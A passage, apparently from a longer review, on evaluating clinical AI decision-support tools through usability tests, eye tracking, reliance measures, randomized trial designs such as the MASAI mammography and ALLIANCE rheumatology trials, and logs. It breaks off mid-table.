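In a usability test, which regulators expect for new medical devices, representative users carry out set tasks while observers note what goes wrong. Asking users to think aloud can reveal the cause of an error. But *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) notes that talking adds to the mental load and can change how people approach the task. Talking also takes time, so evaluators who want realistic timings need participants to work through some cases in silence.

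The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) is a questionnaire in which users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The simplest version averages the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more workload. Because users rate their own performance, a tool that only makes them feel more successful can lower the score.

### Workload, time and accuracy with AICare

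Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, used several of these instruments together. Their tool, AICare, estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. It shows how the risk changed from visit to visit, which measurements influenced it most, and how the patient compares with other patients. A language model adds a short written summary.

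The participants were 16 doctors, nurses and trainees in China, 13 in nephrology and 3 in obstetrics. Each judged ten past patients, five with AICare and five with a static display of the same records. Nine participants used AICare first and seven used it second. The researchers deliberately included some patients for whom the model's prediction was wrong.

| Measure | Participants | Without AICare | With AICare | p-value |
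|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 7 juniors | 51.5 | 45.7 | .028 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 9 seniors | 44.4 | 38.4 | .306 |
| Seconds per case | 3 juniors | 111 | 75 | .130 |
| Seconds per case | 9 seniors | 114 | 132 | .263 |
| Correct assessments | 3 juniors | 73% | 60% | .580 |
| Correct assessments | 5 seniors | 56% | 80% | .253 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | All 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | .018 |

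Workload fell by about six points in both groups. The average drop was slightly larger among seniors but statistically significant only among juniors, so juniors didn't necessarily benefit more. Some of the reduction may have come from the charts rather than the AI predictions. The static display lacked both, so the study can't separate their effects. A third condition with charts but no predictions would have separated them.

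Seniors took 18 seconds longer per case with AICare, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues think seniors used the time to check the AI's reasoning. Screen recordings of 12 participants offer some support for this. Seniors inspected points on the risk curve and switched between past and current data significantly more often than juniors did, but only three of the 12 were juniors. The recordings also don't show whether a doctor was testing the model or struggling to read the chart, which several participants called messy or overwhelming.

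The division into juniors and seniors is unclear. The paper counts seven juniors, defined as having at most five years' experience, but its list of participants includes only five such people.

The accuracy results come from eight clinicians at one hospital, who made 40 assessments with AICare and 40 without it. They got 29 right with it (72.5%) and 25 right without it (62.5%). The apparent decline among juniors was two assessments out of 15. The model alone was right in 80% of the ten cases, a higher rate than the assisted clinicians achieved. That comparison is uncertain because the model's reported sensitivity and specificity imply three deaths among the ten patients, while the paper's case descriptions list five.

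Confidence rose significantly, but accuracy did not. This could be harmful if doctors who feel surer of a wrong answer stop asking colleagues for a second opinion.

Participants gave AICare 63.9 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey, which Zhu and colleagues describe as marginally acceptable. The interviews were more useful for improving the tool because participants pointed out specific problems that the score couldn't reveal. One chief physician noticed that the written summary had flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record had a value of zero for it. An obstetrician doubted the way the system filled in missing measurements.

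### What physicians look at when advice is unsafe

Eye tracking can show whether clinicians return to the evidence before they accept an AI's advice. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 study of chest X-ray reading, argues that final decisions and trust ratings alone can't show this.

In an early experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, nineteen physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin with sepsis in a simulated intensive care room. In each of six scenarios, a physician examined the patient and the records, then chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physician could change the prescription. The researchers had invented the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

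Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

This experiment found no clear sign that doctors studied explanations more closely when a recommendation looked wrong, as they might be expected to do if explanations helped them catch bad advice, but it had too few participants to rule out a modest increase. The explanations were also identical for safe and unsafe advice, so closer reading may not have helped.

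Gaze is also hard to interpret. A physician may stare at a dose because it seems dangerous or because the display is hard to read. Participants blinked 23.7 times a minute while looking at the AI material and 12.0 times while looking at the patient, chart and monitor. Since people tend to blink less when they concentrate, the extra looking at the AI material may not have meant more careful thought. The equipment could not reliably detect some physicians' pupils, which shrank the sample. Filming in a real ward would also raise privacy concerns for patients and staff.

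*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) appears to be the companion paper on safety that Nagendran and colleagues mention. It reports that physicians stopped unsafe AI recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop all the unsafe ones. Junior physicians passed the decision to someone more senior more often than experienced physicians did. A colleague's intervention also persuaded a minority of physicians to follow an unsafe recommendation, an influence that gaze data alone would not show.

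### Stated trust and actual reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a clinician can have one without the other. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured both in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanations compared parts of each scan with similar images from the model's training data.

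The researchers measured reliance by how far clinicians moved toward the model's answer:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213, the weight is 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65, which was also the average in the second stage. With explanations, the average weight rose to 0.71, while agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Neither change was statistically significant, so the study does not support the common claim that explanations increase trust.

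Clinicians would have done better to rely on the model more. Their average error in estimating fetal age was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days when explanations were added, compared with 9.4 days for the model alone. With explanations, they under-relied on the model more than twice as often as they over-relied on it. Reliance varied widely. Two participants agreed with the model on every image in both assisted stages, while another agreed with it only about a third of the time. Clinicians may behave differently in routine work, because sonographers don't normally estimate fetal age by eye.

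Clinicians may be able to tell whether an explanation helps them. Nicolson and colleagues found that those who called the explanations helpful had tended to improve with them (a correlation with a magnitude of 0.74). But the correlation comes from ten people, whom the researchers compared on many characteristics, so it may not hold up in a larger group. Nagendran and colleagues found no relationship between how useful physicians rated an explanation and how often they looked at it. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a useful explanation may take only a glance to understand.

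A trust survey can still show why clinicians might refuse to use a tool. Participants in the ultrasound study rated their willingness to use such algorithms in their own practice at 4.3 out of 5 before the study and 3.5 afterward, even though the model had made their estimates more accurate. A hospital that measured only accuracy might miss this reluctance.

### Showing the AI from the start or as a later check

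Designers also have to decide when to show the AI's output. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested this timing in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnea.

In two conditions, scorers saw the AI's suggestions from the start. In the other two, they first scored the recording alone, then revised their work using the suggestions. One condition in each pair was transparent, meaning scorers could also see the AI's confidence, its threshold for marking an arousal and the signals that influenced it. Each condition used about three hours of one patient's recording.

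Doctors mainly use the number of arousals per hour, so Kraft and colleagues compared each scorer's total with the total from the clinic's original annotations. They divided the scorer's error by the AI's error on the same recording. By this measure, errors with the later check were about a quarter as large as with AI from the start (ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.53), and scorers undercounted by 24 percentage points less. Transparency had no significant effect on the totals.

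Transparency mattered more for individual arousals. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of true arousals a scorer finds with the share of the scorer's marks that are correct. Relative to the AI's own score, the F1 score was 18% higher with transparency overall and 30% higher in the later check. Timing had no significant overall effect on F1.

The results are weaker evidence for the later check than they appear, because each condition used a different recording. All eight scorers judged the same patient within a condition, so adding scorers would not separate the effect of timing from differences between patients. According to the paper's figures for whole nights, the AI overcounted arousals by 58% and 35% on the two recordings for the later check, but by only 13% and 10% on the two for assistance from the start. The AI's error was therefore about four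 times as large in the later-check conditions. A measure that divides by this error could show a fourfold advantage for the later check even if timing made no difference. This ratio may differ for the part of the night that participants scored.

Comparing each scorer's work before and after the later check avoids this problem. Kraft and colleagues scored the accuracy of a total as 1 ÷ (1 + proportional error), so a count that is 25% too high or too low scores 0.80. Average accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with transparent AI and from 0.73 to 0.78 without transparency, but neither gain was statistically significant. No group reviewed the recording a second time without AI, so some of the improvement could also come from the second review itself.

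The measured benefit also depended on the reference annotations. When the researchers used the clinic's annotations, which had also trained the AI, the later check raised the average F1 score from 0.42 to 0.56. When they used a consensus of all the participants' unaided scoring and the clinic's annotations, the average stayed at 0.57. Scorers found 84% of the consensus arousals instead of 69%, but a smaller share of their marks were correct. The AI may have moved them toward one clinic's conventions without making them more accurate.

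The later check also took longer, and most participants preferred the AI's help from the start. A busy sleep laboratory might reasonably choose the faster arrangement, especially while the evidence for better accuracy is so uncertain.

Reviewing AI suggestions after scoring can also bias results in one direction. Scorers added many arousals that the AI suggested but rarely deleted their own. This improves accuracy for scorers who mark too few arousals but reduces it for those who mark too many. One scorer, who already marked far more arousals than the others, went from 156 false arousals to 236 when judged against the consensus.

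When the AI's suggestions were available from the start without explanations, the same scorer checked only the places the AI had highlighted and skipped the rest of the recording. That scorer also had the most accurate total of anyone in that condition. This would look like the best way to use the AI if judged by the total alone, but it leaves nobody to find the arousals that the AI misses. The researchers could see this shortcut because they watched how participants worked.

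### What a small study can find

A usability test needs few participants because a single person can reveal a fault. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants encounters it is:

Chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 15 participants, a fault that affects one user in five has a 96% chance of appearing, but one that affects one user in 100 has only a 14% chance. Seeing no problems in a test therefore doesn't prove that a device is safe. Researchers can make faults more likely to appear by setting up dangerous situations, as Nagendran and colleagues did with the unsafe doses.

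Estimating a benefit takes far more data, because an average gain has to stand out from ordinary variation between people and cases. With 40 assessments per condition in the AICare study, a gain of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 20 points, even if we treat every assessment as independent. An 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gain would require about 340 assessments per condition. At five cases per clinician, that means 68 clinicians instead of eight, and more once we allow for clinicians judging the same patients. Small studies that find a significant benefit also tend to exaggerate it, because a modest true effect reaches significance in them only when chance enlarges it.

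Developers can use what they learn in the laboratory to prepare a small study with real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what researchers should report at this stage. The guideline, DECIDE-AI, came from a consensus process with 151 experts in 18 countries. It covers studies in which clinicians' decisions with the AI affect patients' care, and has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. The topics include the intended users, how the tool fits into care, safety, human factors and how users' performance changes with experience.

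DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional, because studies this small usually can't show whether a tool works better than existing care. It also allows developers to modify the AI during the study, provided they do so safely and report the changes. Such changes would make the result of a large trial hard to interpret, but in an early study they let developers fix a problem as soon as clinicians find it. Vasey and colleagues want human-factors evaluation to continue at this stage even after thorough laboratory testing, since some problems appear only in live use.

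The experts discussed trust at length but left it out of the guideline because there was no commonly accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. They also dropped two proposed items on health economics, which many considered a separate part of evaluation. A study can therefore follow DECIDE-AI without estimating whether a tool is worth its cost. It can also omit a measurement, such as the learning curve, if it reports the omission and explains why. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, a 2025 review, scores published studies against the checklist, but Vasey and colleagues warn that following the checklist does not in itself show that a study's methods are good.

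TU Dresden (2026) announced *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a practical guide for manufacturers and device assessors by Rebecca Mathias and colleagues. Baptiste Vasey and Peter McCulloch, who co-wrote DECIDE-AI, also worked on it. According to the EKFZ for Digital Health, the research center behind the guide, it identifies seven key risks in how people use AI devices, which current approval requirements only partly address. Its recommendations fit into the documentation manufacturers already prepare. The researchers still plan to test the recommendations on actual devices, which could show whether the guide finds dangerous problems that ordinary usability tests miss.

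## Randomized trials in patient care

In a drug trial, researchers treat and measure the same person, but in a trial of clinical AI, the clinician receives the AI's output and the outcome that matters is the patient's. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that researchers often leave this separation implicit. A trial may then seem to show that a model is useless when the problem is how its advice reached clinicians.

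A trial's size is hard to judge when it has many patients but few doctors. A trial with 100,000 patients and 16 doctors tests the AI on only 16 users. Each doctor uses it thousands of times and may handle the thousandth output differently from the first.

### Randomizing patients, clinicians or clinics

When researchers randomize patients, the same clinicians treat both groups, so differences in skill between clinicians largely cancel out. Randomizing patients is also easy, because a hospital can store each patient's group in the medical record or show the AI's predictions only for patients with even record numbers.

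The weakness of this design is that a clinician who sees AI predictions for some patients may treat the others differently. Suppose doctors who have never used a model make the right decision for 80% of patients, and the model raises this to 85%. If they learn from the model to look for a sign they used to miss, they may look for it in everyone and reach 83% in the control group. The trial would then measure a gain of two points instead of five. If they instead come to expect an alert whenever something is wrong, they may check control patients less carefully. Their accuracy in that group could fall to 77%, and the trial would measure a gain of eight points.

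Economists have a method for detecting such spillover, but Raji and Liu say few researchers have applied it to decision aids. A hospital would first randomly assign each clinician to see AI output for, say, a quarter or three-quarters of their patients, and then randomly choose those patients. If the patients treated without AI fare differently between the two groups of clinicians, using the AI has changed how clinicians work without it.

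Randomizing clinicians avoids the problem because each one works either with the AI or without it. But differences in skill no longer cancel out, so precision depends mainly on the number of clinicians. Patients may also see clinicians from both groups, and clinicians may influence their colleagues' opinions of the tool.

Researchers can prevent most of this mixing by randomizing whole clinics or hospitals. Doing so also helps when patients compete for the same resources. If patients flagged by an AI fill the intensive care beds, control patients in the same hospital may have to wait, which would make the AI look better than it is.

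Randomizing clinics instead of individual patients greatly reduces precision, because patients at one clinic tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose 20 clinics each contribute 100 patients, and 5% of the variation in outcomes lies between clinics. The variance of the estimated effect is 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05, or about 6, times as large as it would be if the patients' outcomes were independent. The 2,000 patients therefore provide about as much information as 336 patients randomized individually.

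Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues used this design in Dutch general practices for *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* (2017). Their tool gave advice based on a guideline, not a learned model. They logged how doctors used it and responded to its recommendations, partly to learn why doctors departed from the guideline.

Wang and Baiocchi searched for randomized trials of algorithm assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found 274, of which 149 were medical. Researchers randomized the decision-makers in 189 trials, individual decisions in 52 and groups of decision-makers in 11. Most of the rest compared people before and after they got the AI, without randomizing. Only 68 of the 274 took place in real working conditions, and the others used laboratory tasks or written cases.

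Every trial in the review included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 of the 274 addressed how its effect might change with repeated use. These counts are approximate because an AI tool selected the papers and extracted the data, and one person then checked the results. That person changed 36 classifications on repeated use and 64 on the unit of randomization.

### Four effects of repeated use

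Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate what an AI does on first use from what it does after long use. Suppose a trial has lasted ten weeks, and doctors with different histories make these shares of correct decisions in week 10:

| Before week 10 | In week 10 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 80% |
| No AI | AI | 86% |
| AI | AI | 83% |
| AI | No AI | 77% |

- The **immediate effect** compares doctors using the AI for the first time with doctors who have never had it: 86 − 80 = +6 points.
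- The **habituation effect** compares doctors who have had the AI all along with doctors using it for the first time: 83 − 86 = −3 points.
- The **global effect** compares doctors who have always had the AI with doctors who have never had it: 83 − 80 = +3 points. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The **skilling effect** compares doctors who have just lost the AI with doctors who have never had it: 77 − 80 = −3 points. A negative value indicates deskilling, a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with AI.

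The global effect matters most to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool. In this example, a short trial would overestimate it, because the trial would measure something close to the immediate effect of six points. Switching the AI off for doctors who are used to it would also show a difference of six points (83 − 77), but half of that would come from the decline in their unaided performance.

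When the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, doctors may have begun to accept the AI's mistakes or to ignore its good advice. The two effects don't distinguish between these explanations, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Counting doctors' responses to correct and incorrect advice separately would be a more direct way to tell. Initial harm that shrinks with use suggests that doctors need practice with the tool before they use it on patients.

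The effects also help explain why a benefit changes over time. Suppose the AI in the example improved decisions by four points in week 1 and three in week 10. A simple trial would show only a one-point decline, even if the immediate effect had risen from four points to six, perhaps because patients in week 10 were harder to diagnose, and habituation had taken away three. A hospital that saw only the overall decline might miss the habituation, which training could fix.

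### The stepped double wedge

Measuring all four effects requires clinicians with all four histories at the same time. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, everyone starts without the AI and adopts it at a randomly chosen time, as the 45 wards did in the sepsis screening trial. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design adds clinicians who start with the AI and lose it at randomly chosen times, some who always have it, and some who never do.

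They also derive how many clinicians to put on each schedule, choosing the numbers that keep the total error in the four effects as small as possible in the worst case. For 100 clinicians and five periods, their formula gives approximately:

| Schedule | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Never have the AI | 15 |
| Always have the AI | 12 |
| Get the AI in period 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 10, 10, 10 and 12 |
| Lose the AI in period 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 7, 7, 8 and 9 |

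In period 5, researchers would estimate the skilling effect by comparing the nine clinicians who have just lost the AI with the 15 who never had it. They would estimate the global effect by comparing the 12 who always had it with the same 15. An ordinary trial that gave the AI to half of the clinicians throughout would compare 50 clinicians with 50 others.

If clinicians' accuracy within a period has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the global effect in period 5 is 3.9 points in the double wedge and 2.0 in the ordinary trial, so the double wedge would need nearly four times as many clinicians to match the ordinary trial's precision. The loss of precision is smaller early on, since 83 of the 100 clinicians contribute to the estimate in period 2.

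Randomizing individual decisions is usually more precise than the double wedge, but it can make people rely less on the AI because they see it for only some of their cases, a bias that Raji and Liu model. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, and long exposure on every case makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to match its recommendation. Clinicians who see it on half their cases gain only half of that increase, so they match it 10 points less often than they would with full use. Each point of agreement adds 0.7 points of accuracy (0.85 − 0.15), so the trial underestimates the AI's benefit by seven points. If exposure instead makes clinicians lose patience with false recommendations and rely on the AI less, the same design overestimates the benefit.

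In this calculation, growing reliance improves accuracy because the extra agreement applies equally to right and wrong recommendations. Real clinicians may follow the model more on difficult cases, where it is wrong more often. If so, the bias could differ in size or direction.

A biased but precise estimate can still be closer to the truth than an unbiased, imprecise one. In one set of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, where exposure increased agreement by up to 20 points, the double wedge gave the better estimate of the global effect only with more than about 175 clinicians. When the increase was up to 10 points, the threshold was about 833. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers, so most researchers who want only the global effect would do better with a simpler design. The double wedge is worth using when a hospital also needs to measure habituation or deskilling and can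 recruit enough clinicians.

The design also requires hospital software that tracks where each clinician is in their schedule, and clinicians who accept losing a tool partway through the trial. The analysis assumes that clinicians don't influence one another, that the model stays the same, and that the AI affects each patient only through the decision about that patient. The last assumption fails if a tool saves doctors time that they then spend on other patients. The method also doesn't cover language models that adapt to their users.

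### MASAI: AI in Swedish breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomized 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in European screening programs. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

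The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For mammograms with scores from 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images. The radiologists were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Uptake was nearly complete by design, because the AI determined which worklist each mammogram went to and scored all but 0.7% of them.

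*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancers and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

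| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI workflow if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, just meets that standard. The trial therefore shows that radiologists can do 44% fewer readings without a large increase in missed cancers. The lower rate of interval cancers with AI could be due to chance.

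The increase in sensitivity needs careful interpretation for a different reason. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Adding the cancers found at screening gives 420 known cancers with AI and 355 without it. Because the trial randomized the women, about the same number in each group should have had cancer to begin with, so most of the 65 extra cancers with AI probably have counterparts in the control group that hadn't yet been found. Finding such cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and finding those also raises the measured sensitivity.

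The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue. AI didn't increase detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. The published results don't include deaths from breast cancer.

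MASAI counted readings but did not time them. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report on the first 80,033 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimated that the AI group's readings would take one radiologist 4.6 months less than standard double reading. They assumed that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, with or without AI. Based on the final counts, each reading would have to take 79% longer with AI to eliminate the saving, so a substantial saving is likely, though its size is uncertain.

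In the interim results, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7. At 50 mammograms an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer found, compared with about four hours for scores of 8 and 9. A screening program might want the AI to clear the lowest-risk mammograms by itself, but MASAI didn't test this.

Radiologists often rejected the AI's strongest warnings, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women in the extra-high-risk group. Recalling the whole group would have added about 400 recalls to the total of 1,110. Hernström and colleagues argue that this shows the value of leaving the final decision to radiologists. To measure that value, researchers would also need to know how many of the women who weren't recalled later turned out to have cancer.

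The benefit may have grown during the trial. Radiologists using AI had found 20% more cancers by the interim report and 29% more by the final one. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers among 13,047 women with AI and 59 among 12,848 without it, or 57% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use AI better and trusted it more after seeing the test results of women they had recalled. Chance could also explain the change. If the true benefit had stayed the same, a difference this large between the two phases would arise about one time in six. Some cancers from the earlier phase may also have been recorded after the interim count.

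Detection without AI also fell slightly between the two phases, from 5.1 to 4.6 per 1,000 women. This drop is well within chance, but the trial can't separate growing skill with the AI from weaker reading without it, because every radiologist saw the AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. The confidence intervals also treat the women's results as independent and don't account for how differently other radiologists might respond.

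### A certified assistant that saved time but not accuracy

ALLIANCE, a 2026 trial led by Johannes Knitza of Marburg University, randomized clinicians instead of patients. It tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that can be sold for medical use under European rules. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three rheumatic diseases from published case reports. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. No patients took part, so the trial measured physicians' decisions and time but not patients' health.

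All the physicians first gave a diagnosis unaided. Half then used Prof. Valmed, while the others could use any resource except a language model, according to Syfrah's copy of the trial registration.

| | Prof. Valmed | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct leading diagnosis before | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis after | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three, after | 49.2% | 39.2% |
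| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the before-and-after figures. Physicians who used the AI improved by 11 points, but the control group, who looked things up in other ways, improved just as much. Without that group, the researchers might have credited the AI with the gain.

Prof. Valmed saved 112 seconds per case, more than half of the time the control group took. Whether this makes it more efficient depends on how confident we can be that accuracy didn't fall. Even if we treat the roughly 120 diagnoses in each group as independent, the results are compatible with accuracy anywhere from 14 percentage points lower to 10 points higher. If accuracy were 14 points lower, using it for 100 cases would save about 187 minutes and lose 14 correct diagnoses, one for every 13 minutes saved. MASAI set a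 limit in advance for how much worse the main outcome could get. ALLIANCE was designed to detect an improvement, so its failure to find one doesn't establish that the two ways of working are equally accurate.

Using only three cases makes the result even less certain, and recruiting more physicians wouldn't fix this. Prof. Valmed by itself also gave the correct leading diagnosis 33.3% of the time. With three other diseases, both its accuracy and the physicians' might have been very different.

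Physicians' accuracy with the AI matched that of the model alone, as we would expect if they mostly adopted its answer, and Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance in an exploratory analysis. Physicians using the AI rated their confidence at 57% on average, far above their accuracy. But confidence also rose and exceeded accuracy in the control group, with no significant difference between the groups, so the AI doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence.

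### When a trial finds no benefit

A trial can find no benefit because a step between the prediction and the patient's outcome failed, or because the trial had too few patients or clinicians to detect a real benefit. Records of each step help researchers find the cause. In the trial of automated sepsis pages, for example, records showed that staff did not deliver all of the extra treatment they ordered.

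Wang and Baiocchi provide a calculation that helps to separate a poor model from an ignored one. It requires silent deployment in the control group, which means running the model on those patients and recording its output without showing it to clinicians. Researchers can then compare how often decisions match the model's recommendation in each group:

Effect on the decisions the AI changed = overall effect ÷ increase in the share of decisions that match the AI

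Suppose two trials of yes-or-no decisions both find that clinicians are right 82% of the time, with or without AI. In one trial, 80% of decisions match the model in both groups, so showing its advice changed nothing. The hospital should find out whether clinicians saw the advice and why they didn't follow it. In the other, agreement rises from 80% to 90% with AI, so clinicians changed a tenth of their decisions to match the model. Because accuracy stayed the same, half of those changes must have been wrong, so a clearer display wouldn't help.

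The calculation assumes that seeing a recommendation never pushes a clinician away from it. If some clinicians react against the AI while others follow it, agreement could stay at 80% even though the AI changed many decisions.

A 2026 trial of an assistant in Epic's record software had a mixed result, which shows how hard it is to interpret low uptake. The assistant summarizes a patient's chart and makes no prediction, but clinicians still have to open the summary and decide whether to trust it. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes how Chin and colleagues randomized 284 outpatient clinicians in 42 specialties to work with or without the assistant for 90 days.

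The software produced 74,474 summaries, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. This share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. The software saved an average of 1.2 seconds per charting encounter.

Low uptake can't fully explain such a small saving. If the whole saving came from the 14.2% of summaries that clinicians used, each of those saved about 8.5 seconds (1.2 ÷ 0.142), assuming one summary per encounter. If the others had saved as much, using every summary would have saved only 8.5 seconds per encounter. The true figure would probably be lower, because clinicians may have chosen the summaries that looked most useful. To save a minute per encounter at the actual rate of use, each summary used would have had to save about seven minutes.

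Distrust may explain both the small saving and the low uptake. In the trial, 57.1% of users reported concerns about inaccuracies or other limits of the tool, and a clinician who checks a summary against the chart may save no time by reading it. A comparison of sample summaries with the original charts would be needed to tell whether the summaries were inaccurate or clinicians were too suspicious. The software also generated summaries automatically, perhaps including some for patients the clinician already knew well, so the 14.2% uptake may understate how often clinicians used the summaries that could have helped them.

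In the third month, 66.2% of clinicians still used the tool, despite the headline that they had rejected it. They also reported less burnout, and their ratings of how demanding their work was fell by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale, though this doesn't necessarily mean they worked faster. Because they knew whether they had the assistant, some of the improvement in these self-reports may reflect what they expected of it. All of the reported outcomes concern clinicians, so they don't show whether the summaries helped or harmed patients.

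### One version in one workflow

A positive trial shows that one version of a model, used in a particular way by particular clinicians, did better than the care it replaced. MASAI tested Transpara 1.7.0 on one manufacturer's mammography machines at a single reading center, where most of the radiologists were experienced. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7.0 with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, so more of those cancers would go to two readers in MASAI's workflow. But the share of interval cancers given the top score was about the same in both versions (44.5% and 45.0%), so the update may do little to help find the cancers that screening now misses.

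A better model might also change how radiologists read mammograms. If they learn that patients with low scores almost never have cancer, they might spend less time on those patients' mammograms. The MASAI researchers plan to store the trial's mammograms and run updated software on them. This will let them compare the new scores with the trial's outcomes, but it won't show how radiologists would have responded to those scores.

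The workflow may matter as much as the software. Hernström and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, one in Sweden and one in Hungary, in which adding AI to a single radiologist's reading found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading, compared with 29% more in MASAI. They suggest that different software or the way AI fitted into the reading could explain the gap. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another workflow, which adds to radiologists' work. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score sends it to a consensus meeting even if neither of them found it suspicious.

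Radiologists in MASAI saw risk scores, could view marks on the images, were instructed to recall most women at the highest risk, and did second readings only where the risk was high. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes, so a hospital that adopted the marks but not the scores couldn't assume it would find 29% more cancers.

The benefit also depends on what the AI replaces. In an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a US radiologist pointed out that American clinics don't routinely have two radiologists read each mammogram. They have no second reading to drop, so MASAI's 44% saving doesn't apply to them. They might still find more cancers with AI, but the trial compared AI with double reading, so it doesn't show how much AI would add to a single reader.

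Results can differ even between trials by overlapping research teams. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students using a different language model were more accurate than both the model alone and students using conventional resources. However, they averaged 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the conventional-resources group. In ALLIANCE, physicians were faster and no more accurate. The tools and the users' experience both differed, so neither result establishes what language models in general do for diagnosis in rheumatology.

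Developers can't run a trial of 100,000 women for every update, but they could have radiologists read the same past mammograms with the old and new versions to see whether the update changes their decisions. Such a study couldn't establish the effect on interval cancers, and it would miss changes that appear only after months of use.

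## Records of AI systems in routine use

A hospital's computer logs may show changes that appear only after months of use. The software that displays predictions can store when each one appeared and how the clinician responded, and the medical record holds the orders and results that followed. Logs can cover every patient and clinician. But who sees the AI's output and who acts on it are not randomized, so the logs show what happened after an alert but not what would have happened without it.

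| What the log stores | Measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | Alerts per patient or per shift | Whether anyone noticed |
| Output opened | Uptake | Whether anyone read it |
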